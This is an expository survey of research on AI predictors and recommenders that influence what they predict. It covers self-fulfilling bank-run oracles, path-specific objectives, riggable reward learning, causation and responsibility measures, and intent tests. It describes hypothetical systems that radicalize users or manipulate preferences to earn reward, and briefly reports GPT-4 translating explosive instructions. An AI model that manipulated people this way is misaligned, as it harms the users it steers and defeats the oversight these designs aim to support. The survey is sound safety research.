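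A recent experiment shows how a predictor can appear to improve when only the people around it change. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, had 201 people play five rounds of a game with two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had supposedly predicted that the player would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. There was no prediction algorithm, and the "AI" predicted one box in every round for some players and two boxes in every round for the rest.

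Overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, although the prediction policy never changed. The rise came from players whom the system always predicted would take both boxes, because fewer and fewer of them took only box B. Naito and Shirado interpret this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The payments may explain part of the rise, since box B was always empty for these players and taking it alone earned them nothing. Either way, a predictor that had no incentives and could not learn became more accurate because people adapted to it.

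### More than one oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

If two newspapers cover the healthy bank, each with its own counterfactual oracle and its own 1% chance of erasure, each oracle's best answer depends on the other's. When one oracle's answer is erased, the other newspaper still prints its answer 99% of the time. If that answer is "run", a run follows with probability 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.94, so the best answer for the oracle whose answer was erased is also "run". The same holds with the oracles swapped, so both can make the self-fulfilling prediction "run" even though neither gains by influencing the bank. They could equally well both answer "no run", and the design doesn't determine which answer they settle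 on.

The newspapers want to know how likely a run is when both answers go unread. They could reward the oracles only when both answers are erased, but if the erasures are independent, that happens in only one episode in 10,000. Using a single random draw to decide whether to erase both answers would be more practical, though the rival newspapers would have to agree to it.

### Path-specific objectives

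*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a general method for ignoring influence on "delicate" variables, which are hard to specify a good reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Political opinions are an example. Designers could not just reward a recommender for producing the right opinions, because it may be unethical for them to rank opinions at all.

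A path-specific objective leaves out the effects of a decision that run through a chosen variable. Designers pick a default action and work out what value the delicate variable Z would have after it. They then score each action a as

U(a, Z after the default action)

The action has all its usual effects except that Z takes its default value. The counterfactual oracle fits this form if the run is the delicate variable and silence is the default action. Erasures make its score easy to obtain, because designers can check an answer against the outcome without anyone reading it. A recommender's designers have to estimate its score from a model, because users cannot click on a post they have not seen. Farquhar and colleagues note that for effects lasting more than one time step, no experiment can determine the score without further assumptions.

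Suppose the recommender's default is the neutral post. Each post's score is then the number of clicks it would get if it had not changed users' opinions, which is the nested counterfactual calculated earlier. In version A, both posts score 2.3, so the recommender no longer gains by making people extreme, but it could still show everyone the provocative post. In version B, the scores equal the actual clicks, so the recommender keeps showing the provocative post.

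The objective makes a clearer difference in a mixed case. Suppose everyone clicks 3 times after the neutral post, while after the provocative post moderate users click 2 times and extreme users click 5 times. The provocative post gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8 clicks on average. But the objective scores it using the opinions users would have after the neutral post, which gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3. This is less than the neutral post's 3, so the recommender switches to the neutral post.

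The choice of default matters, as does the choice of baseline for an impact penalty. If the default were the provocative post, that post would score 3.8 and the recommender would keep showing it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest taking the default from a policy that people trust. If that is impractical, designers can use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or hold it at its present value. Several earlier proposals hold the variable fixed, for example by scoring a recommender with a frozen model of users' original preferences.

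An agent with a path-specific objective does not try to protect the delicate variable, whereas an agent with an impact penalty might. In one test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them. An agent with a path-specific objective is scored as if the person stayed on the path, so it takes the long route. But if the person ends up in the river anyway, for example because the agent made a random move, the agent takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, because the agent can respond to events without having caused them on purpose.

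Another test of the method used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users in the simulation become more interested in whatever topics they see. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Random recommendations also caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing users the same topics.

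Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the variable is also stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable, because many things already influence people. The constructed recommender is a counterexample, since a single post makes half its users extreme. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that proving a variable stable remains an open problem, although a harmful case can prove it unstable.

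### Variables that move together

An ignored variable can also still affect an agent's choices if the agent must learn how the world works from data. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) illustrates this with a mobile game that earns money by selling weapons. The game matches a new player with a skilled opponent who carries a flashy, expensive mace. The player loses, concludes that the mace is the best weapon and buys one. To prevent this, the designers set the matching system to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

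But the match also teaches the player how to use a mace. In the data, the new ranking and the new skill always occur together, so the system never observes someone with the skill and the old ranking. It may attribute the purchase to the skill, in which case holding the ranking fixed changes nothing and the system goes on promoting the mace.

The same could happen to the version A recommender. Suppose that extreme users, and only they, pick up the slang of an extremist movement. A model trained on past clicks could attribute the extra clicks to either the opinion or the slang, since both explanations would fit the data perfectly. If it attributes them to opinion, the provocative post scores 2.3 with opinions held fixed. If it attributes them to slang, the post still scores 3.8, and the recommender continues to radicalize people.

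One of the researchers whose proposal Armstrong and Gorman criticized replied that removing a control incentive had never ruled out influence as a side effect, and that they now preferred the term "instrumental control incentive" for this reason. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than that, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The slang example supports Armstrong. The recommender in that example behaves the same as it would with no safeguard, so calling the result a side effect understates the failure.

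The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem because an erasure is a future random event. Armstrong and Gorman point out that such an event is independent of everything an agent does now, so no other variable can substitute for it.

Ignoring influence can still help when the model is accurate. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) describes the general technique: choose the best action in a deliberately altered model of the world, then carry it out in the real one. In a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post, Holtman imagines a recommender that shows five posts in a row. Users click through to each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but anyone who does becomes fascinated by pandas and clicks on the other four. Five panda posts would therefore get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts about 0.97. A recommender that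 ignores its effect on users' interests calculates an average of only 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it shows the cat posts.

Designers could respond to the slang problem by also holding fixed slang and anything else that changes with opinion. Holtman notes that each variable held fixed makes the agent less able to pursue its actual goal. If designers fixed enough variables, it would be simpler to choose posts at random.

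### No influence on average and no influence at all

Some agents learn their objective from people while already pursuing it, so they can steer people towards objectives that are easy to achieve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that would prevent this. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's behavior cannot change the objective it will learn on average. It is uninfluenceable if the agent learns its objective only by discovering facts about its environment that its behavior does not alter.

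A hypothetical shopping assistant illustrates the difference. Each customer is equally likely to prefer red or blue shoes, and the shop is equally likely to stock only red or only blue. The assistant earns a reward for selling customers the color they want. It can either ask customers which color they prefer or show them an attractive photo of the shoes in stock, which makes everyone want the color the shop has.

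Half the customers end up wanting red shoes whether the assistant asks or shows the photo, so the process is unriggable. But it is not uninfluenceable, because the photo changes the mind of every customer whose preferred color is out of stock. The assistant also benefits from showing the photo, since it then sells to all its customers, compared with half if it asks. A test for average influence would not detect this manipulation.

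Armstrong and colleagues prove that an uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. The converse also holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

For the healthy bank, the risk of a run is 0.10 after both "no run" and silence, so the counterfactual oracle has no influence on average. But as with the two populations of users, printing "no run" could still prevent some runs and trigger others, changing the outcome in up to 20% of weeks.

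### Several self-fulfilling answers

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) drew on the counterfactual approach in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They proposed an AI system that only makes predictions, and suggested that it could make them for an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads the answer knows they are not in that world. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the oracle's answer describes the wrong situation, as it did for the shaky bank.

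The alternative is to ask for an answer that will still be correct after people have read it, but there may be several such answers. Suppose the oracle reports the probability of a run, and depositors react to any figure of 0.5 or more as they would to "run" and to any lower figure as they would to "no run". At both the healthy and the shaky bank, announcing 0.10 then makes the probability 0.10, and announcing 0.95 makes it 0.95. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would announce 0.95, because the outcome would then be closer to certain and its average squared error would be 0.0475 instead of 0.09.

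*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with consequence-invariant training, which must contain no signal that rewards or selects a predictor for the consequences of releasing its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and later outcomes can enter only as ordinary data for a future training run. This excludes some routine practices. For example, a developer could not release two versions of the bank predictor and keep the more accurate one, because that would favor the version that announces 0.95.

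The formal definition uses relabelings of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if applying such a relabeling to the predictors does not change how training treats them. Bengio and colleagues illustrate what this rules out with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance that it moves right equals the probability the predictor announces, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every announcement in that range is self-fulfilling. A predictor could steer the marker to position 5 by favoring "right" when the marker is below 5 and "left" when it is above.

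Swapping left and right is an allowed relabeling here because the two directions are initially equally likely. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore push as hard to the left at −3 as it pushes to the right at 3. It cannot steer towards 5, because that would require pushing right at both positions. But it could still steer towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that consequence invariance does not rule this out.

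Invariance does not decide between 0.10 and 0.95 for the bank. A relabeling cannot swap "run" and "no run" if one was more likely than the other to begin with. Bengio and colleagues leave that decision to separate code, which they call the scaffold. The predictor treats each possible announcement as an intervention and estimates what would follow. The scaffold then looks for a number q that satisfies

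q = P(run | do(announce q))

If several numbers satisfy the equation, the scaffold has to choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Under that rule, it would announce 0.10 for both banks. If no number satisfies the equation, the scaffold can announce one that comes close. It can also withhold an answer that would raise the risk of harm too far above what it would be if the scaffold said nothing.

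For the shaky bank, announcing 0.10 cuts the risk of a run from 0.60 to 0.10. The influence is large and deliberate, but it comes from a rule that people wrote and can inspect, not from something the predictor learned in training.

Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, measured before training begins, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both numbers should be small for harms that require many coordinated errors, but neither can be calculated directly in practice. The proof covers only a single predictor, not several that interact, as the two newspapers' oracles did.

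Heitzig would remove the choice altogether by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the oracle reports the set C. The oracle reports the smallest set for which

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

This means that whichever part of the set readers act on, the resulting probability is also in the set, and that every value in the set can arise in this way. The empty set counts as a part and represents saying nothing. Enlarging the set never removes a possible reaction, so the Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that equations of this kind have a smallest solution.

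One finds the set for the bank by starting with the risk when nothing is announced, then repeatedly adding the risk that would follow from announcing the previous value. The healthy bank's risk is 0.10 when nothing is announced, and announcing 0.10 leaves it there, so the set contains only 0.10. The shaky bank's risk is 0.60 when nothing is announced. Announcing 0.60 raises it to 0.95, and announcing 0.95 keeps it there. If depositors treat a set of high probabilities like a single high one, the smallest set contains 0.60 and 0.95.

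Heitzig proves a general version of this for answers in the form of a range. The proof assumes that announcing a higher probability never lowers the actual one, that the reaction changes smoothly, and that the reaction to a range always falls within the reactions to its individual values. Under these assumptions, the answer runs from the probability under silence to the self-fulfilling value that repeated announcements would lead to, so it depends on where the probability starts. In Heitzig's main example, a startup's chance of success has self-fulfilling values of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. If the probability under silence is 0.4, the smallest set includes 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9.

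The table compares the four designs when each reports probabilities.

| Design | Healthy bank: report | Resulting risk | Shaky bank: report | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for accuracy when read | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Counterfactual oracle | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Least harmful self-fulfilling answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Smallest self-consistent set | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 and 0.95 | 0.95 |

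The set-valued oracle has no choice of answers to exploit, but it does as much damage to the shaky bank as the counterfactual oracle. Heitzig accepts that answers will influence events, since people consult oracles to act on the answers. The smallest set also leaves out 0.10, the one self-fulfilling answer that would probably save the bank, because readers starting from silence would never arrive at it. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value. For the shaky bank, it would include both 0.10 and 0.95, and the outcome would depend on how depositors reacted to such different figures.

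Only the scaffold that searches for the least harmful answer protects the shaky bank, and it can do so only because someone has specified that a bank run is harmful. If the same scaffold instead selected the most accurate self-fulfilling answer, it would announce 0.95.

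## Intent, actual causation and responsibility

The measures so far describe what a recommender or an oracle does across many users or many weeks. When one person has come to hold extreme views, a relative, a regulator or a court will want to know what caused it. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, call general inquiries prospective, because they concern whether one variable could affect another. A retrospective inquiry is a search for the actual cause of an outcome in a single case, given everything relevant that happened.

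### When two recommenders are each enough

Under the traditional test, which lawyers call the but-for test, something is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test works well for a single recommender. By this test, the provocative post is a cause of extreme views in a user with resistance E = 0.3, but not in a user with E = 0.05, who would have become extreme after either post.

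In an extended version of the invented example, a user has two apps, a video app and a news app, each with its own recommender. The user becomes extreme if E is below 0.1, or if E is below 0.6 and at least one app shows a provocative post. Both apps show one to a user with E = 0.3, who becomes extreme. If either app had shown a neutral post instead, the other app's post would still have made the user extreme. Neither post passes the but-for test, so each app's company could truthfully say that its own choice made no difference. Yet the user would have stayed moderate if both apps had shown neutral posts.

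### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl's solution is to look for dependence under a contingency, which is a hypothetical setting of some of the other variables. Their definition has three conditions. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some permitted contingency, the outcome would not have happened if the event had been different.
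3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

The third condition removes irrelevant details. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would together also count as a cause.

The versions of the definition differ in which contingencies they permit. The original version allows other variables to take values they did not actually have. If we set the news app's post to neutral, the user's opinion depends on the video app's post, so that post is a cause. By the same reasoning, the news app's post is a cause too. To avoid being too permissive, the original version also requires that the outcome still happen under the contingency when the event is unchanged, even if variables on the path from the event to the outcome return to their actual values.

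*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) proposed a simpler version in which a contingency can only hold variables fixed at their actual values. The news app showed a provocative post, and if that post is held fixed, the user is extreme whatever the video app does. The user becomes moderate only if both posts are changed. Under the modified definition, the two posts together are therefore the cause, and each is only part of a cause.

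Halpern sees an advantage in each result. The original version counts each post as a cause. The modified version distinguishes this case from one in which both posts were necessary, since each post would then be a cause by itself. Halpern also notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in the modified version. An auditor who used that version and looked only for complete causes would conclude that neither app was a cause.

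The definition can also handle posts that arrive at different times. Suppose the video app's post made the user extreme in the morning, before the news app's post arrived in the evening. Under the but-for test, the video app's post still doesn't count as a cause, because the evening post would have had the same effect. Halpern handles a similar case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first, by adding variables for whose rock hits. Here, for each post, we can add a variable for whether it changed the user's mind. If we freeze the fact that the evening post did not and remove the morning post, the user stays moderate, so the morning post is a cause. Removing the evening post makes no difference whichever variables we freeze, so the evening post is not a cause.

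### Who chooses the variables

Adding variables can also change the result even when the events are the same. In the example of two posts that arrive together, the news company's lawyers could add the variable "made extreme by the news app alone". It is true only if the news app's post is provocative and the video app's is not, so here it is false. Freezing it at false and removing the video app's post leaves the user moderate. The video app's post is now a cause by itself, and the news app's post is not part of any cause. The video company could get the opposite result by instead adding "made extreme by the video app alone".

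Halpern constructs the same case with a forest fire, where lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough. He regards the result as a strength, because someone who includes such a variable has shown that they care whether the fire came about through the lightning. Halpern and Pearl similarly argue that the right debate is about which model best represents the world. This defense is fair in court, where each side can challenge the other's model, but less reassuring for a safety test in which the developer builds the model and nobody contests it.

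Exact checks can also be impractical in large models, because they may have to go through exponentially many contingencies. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) instead sample contingencies at random and calculate a graded score. In their example, a bank rejects all women and checks only men's credit. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, because the bank would also have rejected her if she had been a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit. Freezing the fact that she never failed a credit check shows that her gender was the cause.

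Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when an event is an actual cause. However, a limited sample can miss a rare contingency that matters, and the size of the score depends on how the analyst weights the contingencies.

### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2018), Chockler and Halpern turn the original definition into a number. An event's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

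1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. If the event is not a cause, its responsibility is 0. For the two apps, changing one post makes the other decisive, so k is 1 and each post has a responsibility of 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so each of those voters has a responsibility of 1. The degrees need not add up to 1, and they measure how close an event was to being decisive rather than the size of its contribution. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates the difference with one voter who controls 1,000 votes and another who controls one. The small voter still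 has a responsibility of 1/2, because the large voter could split the 1,000 votes evenly, which would make the single vote decisive.

Responsibility also shrinks as more systems do the same thing. If ten apps each showed the user a provocative post, each would have a responsibility of 0.1. A rule that flagged only systems with a responsibility above 0.2 would flag none of them, and a developer could get under the threshold by splitting one recommender into ten.

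### Blame and what the agent believed

Responsibility depends on what actually happened, which an agent may have had no way to foresee. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame as expected responsibility given what the agent believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks each rifle is equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a blame of 1/10.

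Suppose the video company knows the equation for opinion but not the user's resistance. Its post can make a difference only to the half of users with E between 0.1 and 0.6. If the company is sure that the news app will show a neutral post, its blame for showing the provocative one is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it is sure that the news app will show a provocative post, its blame is 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25.

A company that sincerely believed the post was harmless would have a blame of 0, which would reward developers for not investigating. Chockler and Halpern point out that one can instead use the beliefs an agent should have had. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it endangers patients with high blood pressure has no blame by their own beliefs, but high blame by the beliefs they would have had after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure.

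Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, take a different approach that compares an action with its alternatives. The blameworthiness of action a for an outcome, relative to alternative a′, is

max(0, P(outcome | a) − P(outcome | a′)) × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

The extra cost is zero if a′ costs no more than a, and a larger N gives less weight to costs. The overall score is the highest score over all alternatives. The definition includes costs because we do not usually blame someone for refusing to give up their own life to save another person.

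A single recommender that shows the provocative post has a blameworthiness of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 if we ignore costs. But the modeler has some choice over which costs count. If the 1.5 clicks lost by showing the neutral post counted as a cost and N were 3, the score would fall to 0.25. The recommender would then be *less* blameworthy if the provocative post were more profitable, so an auditor should not accept lost profit as a cost.

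The measure also fails in the same way as the but-for test. If each company is sure that the other will show a provocative post, switching to a neutral one would leave the probability of extremism at 0.6, so each company's blameworthiness is 0.

### Dividing responsibility among agents

The two companies could have prevented the outcome together, though neither could have done so alone. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, prove more generally that a group's actions are a cause of an outcome, in the Halpern-Pearl sense, if and only if the group had a strategy to prevent that outcome while everyone else acted as the model specifies.

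Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, divide responsibility for a bad outcome among agents using the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a total among contributors. For each group of agents, they calculate the probability of the outcome if the group acts as it did and all other agents do their best to prevent it. An agent's responsibility is the amount it adds to this probability when it joins a group, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join.

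Their example is two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. If it brakes, the first car fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Neither brakes, and they crash. The probabilities are:

- 1 if both cars act as they did
- 0.6 if only the second car tries to stop
- 0.2 if only the first car tries to stop
- 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both try to stop

The first car's responsibility is the average of 0.6 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.64. The second car's is the average of 0.2 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.6, which is 0.24. The two values sum to 0.88, the total avoidable risk.

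This guarantee about the total gives the method an advantage over Chockler and Halpern's measure. The method gives each voter 1/11 instead of 1/6 in the 11–0 vote, and gives each of the six winning voters 1/6 instead of 1 in the 6–5 vote. Dividing a recommender into ten parts would still reduce each part's share, but an auditor could recover the full amount by adding the shares.

The drawback is that the car with better brakes gets more of the responsibility. That is reasonable if the only decision at issue is whether to brake. But a company would lower its responsibility score for the crash by sending out a car with poor brakes, unless the model included the decision to send it out.

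Mu and Najib also add operators for degrees of responsibility to a logic for describing what groups of agents can achieve. A designer can then write a requirement, such as a maximum degree of responsibility for a crash, and have software check it. They prove that this checking is in PSPACE, the same complexity class as for a similar logic without the operators. They also show how to compute stable combinations of strategies when each agent weighs its reward against its responsibility.

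### Counterfactual harm

An agent can cause an outcome without harming anyone, because the outcome may be good for the people it affects. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines harm as an outcome strictly worse than the same person would have had under a baseline action. The harm rate is the share of people an action harms, and the harm value is the average loss it causes them.

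Li and colleagues construct an example in which four patients each need treatment twice, with either surgery or medication each time. Surgery gives the better total outcome both times, for a combined score of 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Using medication the second time lowers the score only to 29 and cuts the harm rate to 1/4. They therefore train a policy to maximize the outcome minus the harm rate multiplied by a weight β.

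This resembles the earlier penalty on changed opinions, but counts only changes for the worse. If moderate opinions are the better outcome, the provocative post harms 50% of users in the one-way population and 60% in the two-way population. The neutral post is much better on average, but it still harms 10% of users in the two-way population, who would have been better off with the provocative post.

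Since no experiment can measure effects on individuals, Li and colleagues have to assume a correlation, ρ, between each person's outcomes under the two actions. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the harm rate is

Φ((mean under baseline − mean under action) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between a person's two outcomes. Suppose an action raises the average outcome by 1, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 under both actions. The harm rate is then 24% if ρ is 0 but about 1% if ρ is 0.9, with identical data. Li and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of correlations.

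Counterfactual harm is also a but-for notion. If both apps show provocative posts, the user would have been no better off had only one of them shown a neutral post instead. The table gives each app's score when all the apps serve the one-way population and show provocative posts, each knowing that the others will.

| Measure | Only one app | Each of two apps | Each of ten apps |
|---|---|---|---|
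| Blame (Chockler and Halpern) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Blameworthiness, ignoring costs (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of responsibility (Mu and Najib) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Harm rate (Li and colleagues) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In every column, the posts cause half of all users to become extreme. A regulator who tested apps one at a time for harm or blameworthiness would find a problem only when a single app was responsible. To find the problem in the other cases, the regulator would need a baseline that changes all the apps' posts together.

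### Intent

Courts also care about why someone acted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) develops this into a definition for AI systems. In one of its examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

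Formally, an agent that follows policy π intends to cause the values of a set of variables Y if some alternative policy π′ satisfies

E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U_{Y_π}]

and no smaller set would do. The right-hand side is the expected utility of the alternative if Y took the values it would have had under π. The definition also fixes Y in as few circumstances as possible. In version A, the neutral post would get 3.8 clicks if opinions were as they are after the provocative post, so the recommender intends to make users extreme. This covers only users with a resistance between 0.1 and 0.6, since the others would have had the same opinion anyway. In version B, the neutral post would still get only 2.3 clicks, so the extremism is unintended.

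Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. They show that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formal definition of intent lacks this property. For example, suppose a recommender benefits most when users fall asleep with the app running, but cannot influence whether they do. Under the older definition, the recommender intends users to "watch" only when they are asleep.

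Carey calls this form of intent additive, because it gives the alternative policy the same control over Y that the actual policy has. Carey also proposes a subtractive form, which takes that control away from the actual policy:

E_π[U_{Y_π′}] ≤ E_π′[U]

An agent has subtractive intent if, without its influence on Y, its policy would do no better than the alternative. Both forms of intent have the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive, a path from the decision through Y to utility. They can still give different results once we know the equations. In the table, the provocative post is always the best choice, and the last three columns concern that post's effect on opinion.

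| Case | Clicks after neutral post (moderate / extreme user) | Clicks after provocative post (moderate / extreme user) | Additive intent | Subtractive intent | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2 / 5 | 2 / 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Version B | 2.3 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 3.8 | No | No | No |
| Opinion matters only after the provocative post | 3 / 3 | 2 / 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
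| Opinion matters only after the neutral post | 2 / 5 | 3.5 / 3.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Post and opinion each add a click | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 | No | No | Yes |

The case in which opinion matters only after the provocative post is the mixed case from the discussion of path-specific objectives. In that case, the provocative post is the best choice only because it makes people extreme. But there is no additive intent, because extreme opinions would not improve the results of the neutral post. A recommender that depends on radicalizing people would therefore pass a test for additive intent.

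The definition makes the opposite error when users' opinions affect clicks only on the neutral post. The provocative post then gets 3.5 clicks whatever users' opinions are, so it gains nothing from their being extreme. But the neutral post would get 3.8 clicks if users were already extreme, so the definition attributes additive intent.

When post and opinion each add a click, the provocative post's advantage is 1.5 clicks. Only 0.5 of that comes through opinion, which is too little to account for the choice of post, so neither form of intent is present. Ward and colleagues allow for agents that act for several reasons at once. For example, a donor may want to help people, impress friends and save tax, but would not donate for any one of these alone. The recommender's intent does not show up in a model that omits the post's direct appeal. With a variable for appeal added, appeal and opinion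 together account for the whole advantage, and the recommender intends both.

### Beliefs and behavior

Intent also differs from the instrumental control incentive because it depends on the agent's beliefs, while the incentive depends on how the world works. Ward and colleagues use a well-known example from philosophy, in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wants his uncle dead and causes his death, but he does not intend to kill him by running him over.

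Similarly, a version B recommender would intend to radicalize users, despite having no incentive to, if it wrongly believed that extreme opinions caused clicks. A version A recommender that believed the post directly caused clicks would have the incentive but not the intent. The Q-learner described earlier is harder to classify because it stores only the average clicks for each post, and so has no beliefs about opinions.

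Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioral test of intent, which guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. The test agrees with the belief-based definition if the agent always responds optimally and chooses a policy over the alternative only when that policy is strictly better. When they tested GPT-4 by asking whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user help.

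The test can mislead, as they acknowledge. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. A more plausible explanation is that the extra sentence made the request look more suspicious. Telling a model that an outcome is already guaranteed can also change how it interprets the rest of the prompt, so a difference in behavior is weak evidence of intent.

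### How people assign causation

Legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so it matters how people judge these cases. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with participants in the UK and the US. Participants read a fictional story in which a human and an AI system contributed to a hack of bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each had caused the losses.

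| Story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 |
| Human tells AI to make money, and AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI tells human to make money by hacking | 84 | 56 |
| AI tells human to make money, and human chooses hacking | 93 | 27 |

The but-for test does not explain these ratings. When the human ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the human as without the AI, but they still rated the human as more of a cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that perceived autonomy matters. People may see an AI that follows an order as a tool, whereas a human who receives the same order could refuse.

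Participants also seemed to treat causation as a limited quantity to be divided up. In one experiment, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. With this description, the human's rating fell from 51 to 25 in the story where the AI chose to hack, although the human had done the same thing. Each link in the causal chain was necessary, so Chockler and Halpern's measure would give the human a responsibility of 1 under both descriptions. Mentioning a negligent developer also lowered the human user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged.

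These are opinions about one invented crime, and real jurors would hear far more evidence. But if the effect carries over to court, a defendant who had used an AI system could make their role seem smaller by describing the system as several parts.

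## Measuring the control that humans keep

An AI system can gradually reduce people's control over their lives without causing any single outcome that a court would examine. To detect this, researchers measure how much control people have while the system operates. They use these measures to train and audit AI assistants.

### Assistants that raise human empowerment

An assistant normally has to infer what its user wants, and a wrong guess can make it obstructive. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, avoid the guess by rewarding the assistant for its user's empowerment, the largest amount of information that the user's actions could carry into later states:

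reward = ordinary reward + c × user's empowerment

The ordinary reward covers requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c is the weight on empowerment. In one test, a simulated person stood in the center of a grid, with heavy blocks on all four sides. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal.

| Assistant's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
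|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues. The assistant that raised empowerment did not get stuck like this, but the person took longer to arrive.

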